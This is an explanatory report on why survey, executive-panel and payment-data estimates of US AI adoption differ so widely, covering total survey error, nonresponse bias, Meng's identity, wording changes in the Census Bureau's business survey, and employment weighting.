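# Why estimates of AI adoption and developer sentiment disagree so widely

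## How AI use is measured and where the errors come from

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a prompt. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, statistical agencies, central banks, polling firms, universities and AI companies have published widely differing estimates of how many people and businesses use generative AI. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found that surveys of US firms put adoption between 5 percent and about 40 percent, while surveys of workers put it between 20 and 40 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that this review covered 16 surveys with estimates for mid-2024, so growth over time can explain little of the gap.

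Crane and colleagues attribute part of the spread in estimates to measurement, but they attach more importance to the rapid growth in every time series they had. That emphasis is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether AI use is rising. It is less useful to a forecaster who multiplies the time saved per user by the share of workers who use AI, because the result is eight times larger with a share of 40 percent than with 5 percent. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a broad consensus in favor of better measurement, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labor market.

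Some estimates disagree without being wrong because they have different target quantities. A target quantity is the exact thing a figure should estimate: whose use, of what, how often and over what period. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites research in which 3.7 to 5.4 percent of American firms used AI between September 2023 and February 2024. When firms were weighted by number of employees, the rate over the same months was 20 percent. Both figures can be right because large firms adopt AI more often. Estimates also depend on the adoption threshold, the least amount of use that counts as "using AI". By Allen's figures, fewer than a third of the Americans who use generative AI at work use it daily.

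### The kinds of evidence

An opt-in survey takes answers from whoever sees the invitation and chooses to respond. The best-known surveys of programmers, including the annual survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, work this way. They can reach tens of thousands of people in a specialized occupation at low cost and ask about opinions as well as use. However, researchers cannot determine how likely any given programmer was to take part.

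Polls of workers and the general public ask people about their own AI use. Some polls use a probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Others take volunteers from online panels and adjust the results to resemble the population. For example, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) used nationally representative surveys to measure use at work and at home. Such polls can detect use that employers don't know about, provided respondents recognize AI when they use it and remember using it.

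In a firm survey, one person answers for a whole business. The largest American example is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which runs every two weeks. Firm surveys are good at capturing deliberate adoption and plans for the next few months, but poor at capturing employees' informal use, such as an accounts clerk using an AI tool in a browser tab.

Telemetry is data that software or a service records automatically, such as chat logs, account activity and code change histories. Payment records show which firms or households buy AI subscriptions. Neither source depends on anyone's memory, and they can measure use to the minute or spending to the dollar. But a company's logs cover only its own customers, and payment data leave out everyone on a free plan. Logs also don't directly show whether users thought the answers were good.

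In a randomized trial, researchers randomly decide which workers may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. The trial can show whether AI made a task faster or slower, which survey respondents can only guess. It doesn't estimate how many people use AI, and its results may not apply to workers or tasks unlike those in the trial.

### Total survey error

A poll's margin of error usually covers only sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population it represents. Total survey error is the full gap between the estimate and the true value, from every source. According to Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, the concept arose to draw attention to how the conditions survey organizations actually work in differ from those under which a probability sample gives unbiased estimates. They acknowledge that most surveys never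 try to estimate each component separately, because doing so puts heavy demands on a survey's design, and that the framework has been most useful in planning, when a designer has to balance errors against costs. Readers of published AI statistics can still use it as a list of possible sources of error.

The list has two sides. Representation concerns who answered, and measurement concerns what their answers reveal. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, summarize the version that the survey methodologist Robert Groves and his co-authors set out in 2009. On the representation side, a researcher starts from a target population, finds a list or other route to its members (the sampling frame), draws a sample, collects answers from those willing to give them, and finally weights the answers. Something can go wrong at each step:

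- Coverage error arises because some of the population could never have entered the survey. An online poll of adults misses people without internet access, hardly any of whom use chatbots, and so it overstates use.
- Sampling error comes from questioning some of the people on the frame instead of all of them. If 40 percent of workers use AI, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure within 3 points of that.
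- Nonresponse bias arises because those who answer differ from those who were asked and did not. An invitation to a survey about AI at work probably appeals most to people with something to report.
- Weighting, or adjustment, gives some answers more influence so that the sample matches known facts about the population. It corrects only for the traits it includes. Workers in finance are about three times as likely as workers in accommodation and food services to use generative AI on the job, by Allen's figures. A poll with too many bankers and too few waiters will therefore overstate use even if its weights for age and sex are perfect.

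The first measurement error is specification error, in which a survey question measures something other than the target quantity. Biemer's *Data Quality and Inference Errors* gives the example of a business register that should count employees who were paid in the preceding month but counts everyone on the payroll, including people on unpaid leave. A more consequential example concerns AI. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms find less. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) traces this contradiction to wording. The main European firm survey covers uses such as marketing, while the main US one covered only the production of goods and services. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the reported US rate rose.

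Measurement error is the difference between a respondent's answer and the truth, caused by misunderstanding, poor memory, ignorance or a wish to look good. Allen suggests that the wish to look good may have led people first to underreport AI use and then, within a few years, to overreport it. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about the security of such tools, so employees had a reason to keep quiet about using them. More recently, senior managers may have felt pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Allen presents this as a possibility that needs more research, and it would be hard to confirm because the shift in reporting would make adoption seem to grow faster than it did.

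Processing error arises when staff or software clean, code and tabulate survey answers. For example, analysts must decide how to treat firms that answer "do not know," as about 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents did in late 2025 when asked about AI. If 20 percent of firms in a survey say yes and 10 percent do not know, the reported adoption rate is 20 percent when the uncertain firms are kept in the total and 22 percent when they are dropped. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but a reader who compares the two figures without knowing about the choice could mistake the difference for growth.

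Errors can also offset one another. An online panel that attracts enthusiasts may overstate AI use by about as much as employees who hide their use understate it. The published figure will then be close to the truth by chance, and the errors may not cancel out in the next wave of the survey.

### Bias, variance and the people who do not answer

Statisticians divide error into variance and bias. In *The total survey error framework*, from *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik asks readers to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The scatter of the 1,000 results around their own average is the variance. The distance from that average to the truth is the bias. The standard measure of overall accuracy combines them:

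mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a poll of 1,000 workers, about half of whom use AI, has a bias of 6 percentage points. The variance is about 2.5 in squared points and the squared bias is 36, so the typical error, which is the square root of their sum, is about 6.2 points. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 cuts the variance to about 0.6, but reduces the typical error only to about 6.05 points. Salganik stresses that, by the same formula, a method with a small bias and little variance can come closer to the truth than an unbiased method with high variance.

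How might a bias of 6 points come about? Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the formula for the part that comes from missing answers:

nonresponse bias = nonresponse rate × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

If 40 percent of the people invited to a survey do not answer, and AI users make up 50 percent of respondents but 35 percent of nonrespondents, the nonresponse bias is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. The survey estimate is 50 percent, while the true rate among everyone invited is 44 percent. Coverage error is calculated the same way, using the share of the population missing from the sampling frame instead of the nonresponse rate. If 6 percent of adults are offline and use no AI, while half of those online do, an online poll will be 3 points too high even before any nonresponse bias.

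The formula multiplies the share of people missing by how much they differ from respondents, so a high response rate does not guarantee a small error. Groves and Couper give an example in which respondents report spending an average of $201 a quarter on clothing. If 5 percent of people are missing and they average $501, the survey's estimate is $15 too low. If 40 percent are missing but they average $228, it is only $10.80 too low. The error reaches $120 only when the missing group is both large and very different, at 40 percent with an average of $501. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), an article in *Survey Practice*, calls nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error, although researchers and the public have learned to treat them as a mark of quality.

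Researchers can't calculate the second quantity from the survey alone because nonrespondents left no answers. A follow-up study can sometimes supply it, and need not be large. In the $120 case, Groves and Couper calculate that as few as seven nonrespondents could be enough to reveal the problem. In the case with 5 percent missing and little difference between the groups, the same precision would take more than 20,000 nonrespondents, but the bias in that case is too small to matter.

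### Meng's identity and a survey of programmers

An opt-in survey often has no list of people invited, and so no response rate to put into the formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an expression that works for any sample, random or otherwise:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, a measure of how much those answers vary. ρ (rho), which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between whether people respond and what their answer would be. It is zero when AI users and non-users are equally likely to respond, and positive when users are more likely to respond.

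To derive the identity, let R equal 1 for each member of the population who responded and 0 for the rest, and let G be the answer each person would give. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity. The derivation assumes that people answered truthfully, but it involves no approximation and no assumption about how they came to be in the sample.

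Take a survey with 30,903 respondents, on the scale of Stack Overflow's, and suppose for illustration that the world has 20 million programmers, of whom 80 percent use AI. Then f is about 0.0015 and the square-root term is about 25.4. The standard deviation for a yes-or-no question with a true rate of 80 percent is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. With a correlation of just 0.005, the error is

0.005 × 25.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.051

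or about 5 points, and the survey reports 85 percent instead of 80. The conventional margin of error for a sample of this size is less than half a point. Meng also shows how to convert such a sample into the number of random respondents that would do equally well, approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². Here that number is about 62.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 between using AI and taking the survey means that about 16.4 of every 10,000 programmers who use AI respond, compared with 11.5 of every 10,000 who do not. Users are thus about 1.4 times as likely to respond, which is a plausible assumption for a survey with many questions about AI. Although small, the correlation is about 22 times the roughly 0.0002 that chance alone would typically produce in a random sample from 20 million people.

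The value also has a precedent. Using a very large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400.

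Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample itself, because everyone in it responded. They need the true figure from another source, as pollsters have after an election. There is also no reason to expect ρ to stay at 0.005 as a survey grows. If AI users remain 1.4 times as likely to respond, doubling the sample raises ρ to about 0.007 and the error stays at 5 points. The worked example shows that a small imbalance in who responds can make a large sample inaccurate, but it does not estimate the error in any particular survey of programmers.

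### A test on vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians had a rare chance to check large surveys against a known answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the count of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from state and local offices.

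| Survey | Responses | Route to respondents | Weights | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | include age, gender and state, but not education or race | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | texts and emails to households with known contact details | include age, sex, state, education and race | 14 points |
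| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | online panel with recruitment by post | include age, gender, education, race, income and region | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, whereas the intervals around the Facebook estimates were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the CDC's count was off by 5 or 10 percent, to allow for late and faulty reports.

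Weighting explains only part of the difference. People without a college degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and the Facebook survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 points, which its weights did not correct. But the Census survey did weight on education and race, and still overestimated uptake by double digits. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, roughly as Facebook did, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the same time. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage therefore came from recruitment. Its panel draws on a list of postal addresses and provides tablets and internet access to people who have none, but these offline members were about 1 percent of the sample and cannot account for the whole difference.

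The most troubling finding for AI statistics is that a survey's bias can change over time. In the vaccination surveys, the errors grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, and both large surveys overstated the speed of the rollout as well as its level. Analysts often defend a biased survey by assuming that its bias stays constant, which would make changes from one wave to the next trustworthy. Estimates of growth in AI use could be distorted in the same way if early adopters are also keen respondents. Crane and colleagues report that many different surveys agree AI use is rising, which is good evidence of the direction but much weaker evidence of the pace.

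Small surveys are not necessarily accurate either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. The comparison depended on an official count of vaccinations. No agency registers people when they start using a chatbot, so an AI survey with an error of 14 points could run for years without anyone being able to prove the error.

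### From surveys to digital records

Telemetry appears to avoid these problems, because logs record what people did without asking them. Statisticians call such records found data, which Biemer and Amaya define in *Total Error Frameworks for Found Data* as data not collected primarily for statistical purposes. Several groups have adapted the total survey error framework to such data. *Total error in a big data world* (Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon, 2020) presents a framework for directly comparing errors in surveys and large databases. It applies the framework to the floor area of American homes, comparing a federal energy survey with records from Zillow and two commercial data firms.

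TED-On, a framework by Sen and colleagues for traces of behavior on online platforms, is the closest fit to AI usage logs. The choice of platform replaces the sampling frame. A researcher with every conversation on one chatbot has no sampling error for that chatbot but can still be badly wrong about the public, because the data omit people who use only rival products or none. Researchers must also match accounts to people, which replaces much of an interviewer's work in a survey. One person may have both a work account and a private one, a family or office may share a login, and an automated program may generate traffic that looks human. Some records aren't linked to any account.

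Biemer classifies the resulting mistakes by treating a data set as a table in which each row should represent one member of the population. Rows can be missing or duplicated, and some may not belong there. An analyst who knows that one person occupies three rows can correct for this by giving each row a weight of one third. Often the analyst does not know, and the heaviest users count several times. Whether that matters depends on what is being estimated. A person who sends 200 messages a day to a chatbot should count 200 times in an estimate of messages sent, but only once in an estimate of how many people use it.

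Usage records also have different measurement errors from surveys. Website users usually don't know that a researcher will study their behavior, which removes most of their wish to look good. But the researcher no longer writes the questions and has to infer meaning from records that engineers designed for another purpose. The company can also distort the records by changing the product. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches for symptoms and remedies, tracked official US figures well from 2009 to 2011, but its estimates for the 2012–2013 season were almost double the CDC's. In the explanation Biemer reports, one cause was that Google had begun recommending flu-related searches to people who typed "cough" or "fever", which inflated the searches it was measuring. An AI company can similarly raise its count of active users by adding a chatbot button to software people already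 use.

Combining surveys with usage records partly solves these problems. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) proposes recruiting people through ordinary survey sampling and asking them to share their own records. European data protection law entitles people to obtain these records from the companies that hold them. The researcher then knows whose records they are and can ask that person about them. However, this method increases nonresponse, because each participant has to request a file, store it, let software extract the relevant parts and consent to sharing the result, and some drop out at every stage.

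## How many US firms use AI: 10, 18, 32, 48 or 78 percent

Estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 run from 9 to 78 percent in a comparison by the Economic Innovation Group. Figures from three sources cover most of that range. The Census Bureau asks a very large sample of firms a short question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta shows about 1,000 business executives a list of technologies in its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. These sources produced five quite different figures within about six months.

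| Figure | Source and period | Share of what | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | BTOS, autumn 2025 | firms | AI in producing goods or services, in the last two weeks |
| 18 percent | BTOS, winter 2025–26 | firms | AI in any business function |
| 32 percent | BTOS, winter 2025–26 | workers, counted by employer | AI in any business function |
| 48 percent | Ramp, February 2026 | Ramp's business customers | a paid AI subscription |
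| 78 percent | SBU, November 2025 | workers, counted by employer | any of seven kinds of technology |

### The Census Bureau's question

The BTOS sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, excluding farms and businesses without employees. The Census Bureau divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed once every 12 weeks for a year. Economic Innovation Group puts the response rate at 10 to 15 percent. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a long supplement about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms replied, or around 10 percent. An ordinary two-week wave gets about 20,000 responses. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a rate of 18 percent would be about half a point, so sampling error in the BTOS explains almost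 none of the spread in the table.

From September 2023 until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Allen explains that the designers chose this narrow wording to capture significant use. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts use in production with simple tasks such as drafting emails.

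Under that wording, a furniture maker whose staff write advertisements with ChatGPT should answer no, because the advertisements are not what it sells. A law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT is harder to classify, because letters are part of the service it sells.

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. Real adoption could not have grown that much between consecutive waves. The St. Louis Fed attributes the jump to firms that now reported using AI in marketing, administration, finance and other work the old question had not covered.

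The Bureau tests new questions in cognitive interviews, in which people who would normally fill out the form try a draft and researchers learn how they understand it. One plan for BTOS allowed for at most 30 interviews over two rounds and gave priority to companies that had already reported using AI. Interviews with known users can reveal which uses they leave out and why. They are less likely to uncover firms that would answer no under either wording because they don't realize they use AI, for example when a supplier has built it into their accounting software.

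Differences between industries in the size of the jump support the St. Louis Fed's explanation. By Allen's figures, the rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent when the wording changed, from about 5 percent of firms to about 12. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose by only 47 percent, from about 23 percent to 33. Professional firms sell writing and analysis, so many had probably already counted using AI for them as production, whereas a factory may use AI mostly in the office. The supplement also found that 52 percent of AI-using firms used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development and 41 percent in information technology, while production was among the least common functions.

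### Europe as a check on the wording

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a 32-country survey that measures both firms' use of AI in production and their use of it for any purpose. Firms see a list of eight AI technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organizing business processes, 23 percent for accounting and controlling, and about 21 percent for production. Across the European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

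The St. Louis Fed applied this relationship to the United States. About 7 percent of US firms reported using AI in production in the first quarter of 2025, more than in any of the European countries except Austria and Sweden. The European pattern implies that about 34 percent of US firms were using AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands. By October the production rate had reached 10 percent, which implies that 45.4 percent were using AI for some purpose. But when the Bureau asked about all business functions a month later, only 17 percent of firms reported using AI.

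The European data therefore gave the right direction but overstated the effect by a factor of two or more. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, which could inflate its rates, but the St. Louis Fed found that dropping those firms from the BTOS makes little difference. A better explanation is that naming eight technologies reminds respondents of uses they would not think of when asked a general question. Both BTOS supplements support this. One asked about a wider range of technologies and the other about a wider range of business functions, and both produced higher rates than the single question.

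American firms may also have read "producing goods or services" more broadly than European firms read their production category. In that case, the old 10 percent already included some marketing and administration, and multiplying it by almost five would count those uses twice. The small jump in professional services is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Either way, the comparison is good evidence that the old US figure understated total business use, but it doesn't establish that the true rate was 34 or 45 percent.

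### From 18 percent of firms to 32 percent of workers

The 18 percent figure gives every business the same weight, so a bakery with three employees counts as much as a national retailer. That is appropriate for a question about firms, but a question about workers requires the employment-weighted rate, which is the share of workers at firms that use AI. Bonney and colleagues calculate this rate from the same answers and get 32 percent.

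Published figures are enough to reproduce this result approximately. The rate is the average rate of AI use across firm-size classes, weighted by each class's share of employment. Allen gives each class's share of firms and employment. The Census Bureau reported that 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees, 32 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 19.8 percent of all firms used AI in spring 2026.

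| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Rate of AI use (%) | Contribution to the weighted rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 5.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 26 | 2.0 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 32 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 37 | 20.8 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 19.8 | 31.0 |

The 26 percent for firms with 50 to 99 employees is an assumption, but raising or lowering it by 5 points would change the total by less than half a point. The rate for the smallest class follows from the national rate. If *x* is the unknown rate, then

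0.95*x* + 0.026 × 26 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 = 19.8

and *x* is about 19.3 percent.

The total of 31 percent is within a point of the published figure, even though the size-class rates come from a few months later. Grouping firms loses some information, because a company with 300 employees counts as much toward the top class's 37 percent as one with 300,000. A calculation from individual firms' records can give the larger company a thousand times the weight.

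About two-thirds of the weighted rate comes from fewer than 1 percent of firms, so it is mainly an estimate for large employers. These firms supply only about 2 percent of BTOS responses, or about 440 in a typical wave, so the weighted rate is less precise than the survey's total size suggests. It also counts everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never use AI, such as a security guard at a bank whose analysts use a chatbot.

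Weighting had much the same effect two years earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites Census research that put AI use in February 2024 at 5 percent of firms, or 9 percent when weighted by employment. The weighted rate was 1.8 times the unweighted one, about the same ratio as between 32 and 18 percent. Weighting would have to raise the 5 percent rate about fourfold to match the 20 percent that Brookings reported for the same winter, so the Brookings figure probably rests on a different definition of use.

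### How the executive survey reaches 78 percent

The Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* covers every region of the United States and every industry except agriculture and government. Its staff identify executives from public and commercial sources, telephone them to confirm their position and company, and invite them to join an online panel. About 70 percent of respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers. Respondents are not paid, which Yotzov and colleagues consider a strength because paid online surveys of specialized groups can attract many impostors.

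In November 2025, 1,032 panel members ticked which of seven technologies their business currently used: data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or something else. A business counted as an AI user if the panel member ticked at least one box. The result was 78 percent for any technology and 54 percent for text generation with language models.

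The 78 percent is closer to the share of workers at firms that use AI than to the share of firms that do, because the US results are weighted by employment. Yotzov and colleagues mention the weighting in a note to their chart but describe the figure as a share of firms, and Economic Innovation Group repeats that description. Allen reports that when every firm in the sample counts equally, 69.4 percent use some form of AI and 46.4 percent use language models. The 69 percent in the abstract of *Firm Data on AI* is a separate number that averages the US figure with the results of similar surveys in the United Kingdom (71 percent), Germany (65 percent) and Australia (59 percent).

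Allen considers differences in the surveys' samples and units of analysis the biggest reason for the gap between the BTOS and the SBU. Firms with 250 or more employees supply 27 percent of respondents in the SBU and 2 percent in the BTOS, and large firms adopt AI more often. The St. Louis Fed likewise attributes much of the higher rate in executive surveys to weighting. Weighting by employment does raise the BTOS rate, but only from 18 to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the BTOS and SBU figures.

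A different choice of size weights would not explain much more of the gap. Any weighted average of the four size-class rates in the table is at most 37 percent, the highest of the four. Applying those rates to the SBU's own mix of firm sizes gives about 28 percent, while the SBU's unweighted figure, from a survey taken several months earlier, was 69 percent. Bonney and colleagues found employment-weighted rates of 60 to 70 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, where use is highest. Even those rates are below the SBU's average for the whole economy.

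Two intermediate figures help narrow down the remaining gap. All four rates in the next table are employment-weighted, so weighting accounts for little of the difference from one rate to the next.

| Rate | Survey | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| 32 percent | BTOS | AI in any business function |
| 41 percent | BTOS supplement | employees using AI to help with any work-related task |
| 54 percent | SBU | text generation with large language models |
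| 78 percent | SBU | any of seven kinds of technology |

The 32 and 41 percent figures come from the same survey. The supplement asked whether employees had used AI in the last six months for tasks such as writing emails, summarizing documents or coding. Without weighting, 23 percent of firms answered yes, compared with 18 percent for use in a business function. So at least 5 percent of firms reported that their employees used AI but not that the business did. Some of these firms may have used AI only outside the two-week window, but others evidently distinguish between staff using AI and the company adopting it.

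At the other end, the share of firms using any AI is 24 points higher than the share using language models. The gap consists of firms that ticked at least one box but not text generation. Some may generate images, which most people would call generative AI, but others use machine learning to process data or have robots on a production line. Many such uses predate ChatGPT. Readers who take 78 percent as the share of firms using chatbots will therefore overestimate chatbot use considerably.

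The 13-point gap between 41 and 54 percent is harder to explain. It may understate the true discrepancy, because the lower figure covers any AI and the higher one covers only language models.

### Lists, executives, nonresponse and the wish to look modern

The list of technologies probably explains some of those 13 points as well as the 24. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2018 Census survey that asked 850,000 firms about five named technologies, including machine learning and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them, but most very large firms reported at least some use. In 2026, after three years of ChatGPT, the BTOS question found AI use at only 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees. The comparison is imperfect because the size classes differ, and "very large" may mean thousands of employees, but it suggests that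 large firms in particular report more use when they see a list. The same pattern appears in Europe, where Eurostat's list found far more use than the US question would suggest.

A list also lowers the threshold for counting as an adopter. An executive who asks a chatbot to improve a few paragraphs each week can truthfully tick "text generation". Allen found that 35 percent of SBU respondents personally used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29 percent for between one and five hours. The BTOS question sets no minimum either, but Allen suggests its respondents may have more substantial use in mind after years of questions about production.

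Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of what their firms do. A junior employee who doesn't know may fill out a government form. If all of the 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents who did not know whether their firm used AI were counted as users, the unweighted rate would rise from 18 to about 29 percent. That is the most that "don't know" answers could add, but the calculation does not account for respondents who wrongly answered no.

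The Economic Innovation Group gives two reasons to doubt that better-informed respondents explain the gap. First, Bonney and colleagues compared answers from owners and top executives with those from other staff, including administrative support, and found differences too modest to change the overall rate much. Second, the boss often fills out the Census form in small firms, so if ignorance among junior staff were the main problem, the BTOS should come closest to the SBU there. But it still finds that only about 18 percent of small firms use AI. Both objections seem sound, although an owner who answers a mandatory-looking government form in two minutes may think less carefully than an executive who has joined a panel. On this evidence, executives' better knowledge is a minor cause of the gap.

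The BTOS has a response rate of 10 percent, so nonresponse could in principle distort its estimates badly. If 32 percent of workers at responding firms have an employer that uses AI and the true national figure is 78 percent, then the rate at nonresponding firms would have to be about 83 percent, more than two and a half times as high. No one has shown that nonresponding firms differ that much from responding ones.

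Selection could also raise the SBU's estimate. Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may run better-organized firms, and Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI. For the survey to report 78 percent when the true rate was 32, AI-using firms would have to be 7.5 times as likely as other firms to be in the panel, which is implausible. But a ratio of only 1.7, which is quite possible, would turn a true rate of 41 percent into 54.

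Yotzov and colleagues defend their data by showing that sales and employment growth in the US and UK panels have followed national statistics for about a decade. This is a useful test of whether executives answer seriously. But they first adjusted the survey series to match the average and variability of the official ones. The test therefore shows that the panels move up and down with the economy, but it cannot detect a constant error in level, and a panel with too many AI users could still pass.

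Allen suggests that managers may now overreport AI use because they want to appear modern. This explanation is the hardest to test. Ticking a box takes little effort, but the same US executives reported little benefit from AI so far, with 91 percent seeing no effect on productivity. If they had wanted to impress the Atlanta Fed, they would probably have claimed some gain. This is evidence against wholesale exaggeration, though executives may still have interpreted the list generously. Checking their answers against their firms' software accounts would settle the matter.

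Allen reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online poll of US adults, used generative AI in their jobs. If the poll is right, at least about that share of workers have an employer where somebody uses it. So 32 percent is too low an estimate of the share of workers at firms with any AI use, though it may be a fair estimate for firms that regard AI as part of how they do business. The most defensible range for any AI use is from the low 40s to the mid-50s. The 78 percent figure applies only when robotics and older machine learning count too.

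### What Ramp's payment data measure

Ramp's index uses payment data, rather than a survey, to measure the share of businesses using its expense service that pay for AI models, platforms or tools. According to the Economic Innovation Group, that share rose from 6.6 percent at the beginning of 2023 to 26 percent in January 2025, gained another 13 points within a few months, and reached 48 percent in February 2026. The BTOS rate that month was 18 percent.

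Payment should be a stricter test than use, since free plans do not count. The index also misses subscriptions that employees buy with their own money, and it may miss AI bundled with office software. However, a company of any size counts as an adopter if it buys one subscription for one employee. Neither the exclusions nor this low threshold explains why the share of firms paying for AI at Ramp is more than twice the share using it nationally.

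Coverage is the more likely reason. The index includes only Ramp's customers, and a business that chooses a young technology company to manage its expenses is probably more open to new software than a typical restaurant or building contractor. The Economic Innovation Group warns that the data do not represent national trends unless properly reweighted.

As an invented example of such reweighting, suppose half of Ramp's customers are technology firms, 70 percent of which pay for AI, and half are other firms, 26 percent of which do. The index then shows 48 percent. If technology firms make up only a tenth of the economy, the reweighted rate is

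0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 26 = 30.4

or about 30 percent. But a plumbing company that uses Ramp may still be more enthusiastic about software than other plumbing companies, and weights for industry cannot correct for that.

In the latest reading of Ramp's index, more than half of the businesses in Ramp's records paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half "of all businesses" did, which is a broader claim than Ramp's data support. The index is more useful as a timely indicator of spending among firms that buy technology early, though a change in Ramp's mix of customers could move it without any firm changing its behavior.

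### Did large firms retreat in 2025?

In September 2025, the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It appeared to show that American corporations were losing interest in AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) revisited the chart a year later with newer data.

The claim that large firms were retreating from AI rested on a small part of a large survey. A typical wave had about 440 responses from firms with 250 or more employees, so a rate of 12 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points even under ideal random sampling. Each wave also goes to a different panel from the one before, so a drop between waves may reflect which firms received the form. Averaging six waves includes every panel once and reduces the margin to a little over 1 point. Even so, a fall of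 about a point between two such averages would be weak evidence of a retreat.

The old series rose over a longer period. In Willison's chart of six-wave averages, every size class began at 3 to 5 percent in late 2023 and reached 7 to 13 percent by September 2025, with the largest firms highest. Allen found that growth in the overall rate slowed in the second quarter of 2025, so Apollo had some reason to look for a change. But the overall rate still grew by 68 percent in the year to September, and the rate in finance grew by 127 percent with no sign of a slowdown.

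The old question covered only production, so a large company that ended a pilot in its factories while giving thousands of office workers a chatbot would have changed its answer from yes to no. The Census Bureau changed the question two months after Apollo's chart appeared, so the old series cannot show whether the dip would have lasted. Under the new question, use among the largest firms rose from 37 percent in spring 2026 to 40.7 percent in the data published on October 22.

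A separate UK survey also provides evidence against a general decline in AI use in 2025. The Bank of England asked its panel of executives the same AI question twice, and the share of UK businesses using at least one AI technology rose from 61 percent (February to April 2025) to 71 percent (November 2025 to January 2026). Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year in all four countries, which should provide more information about growth than the single US reading from November 2025.

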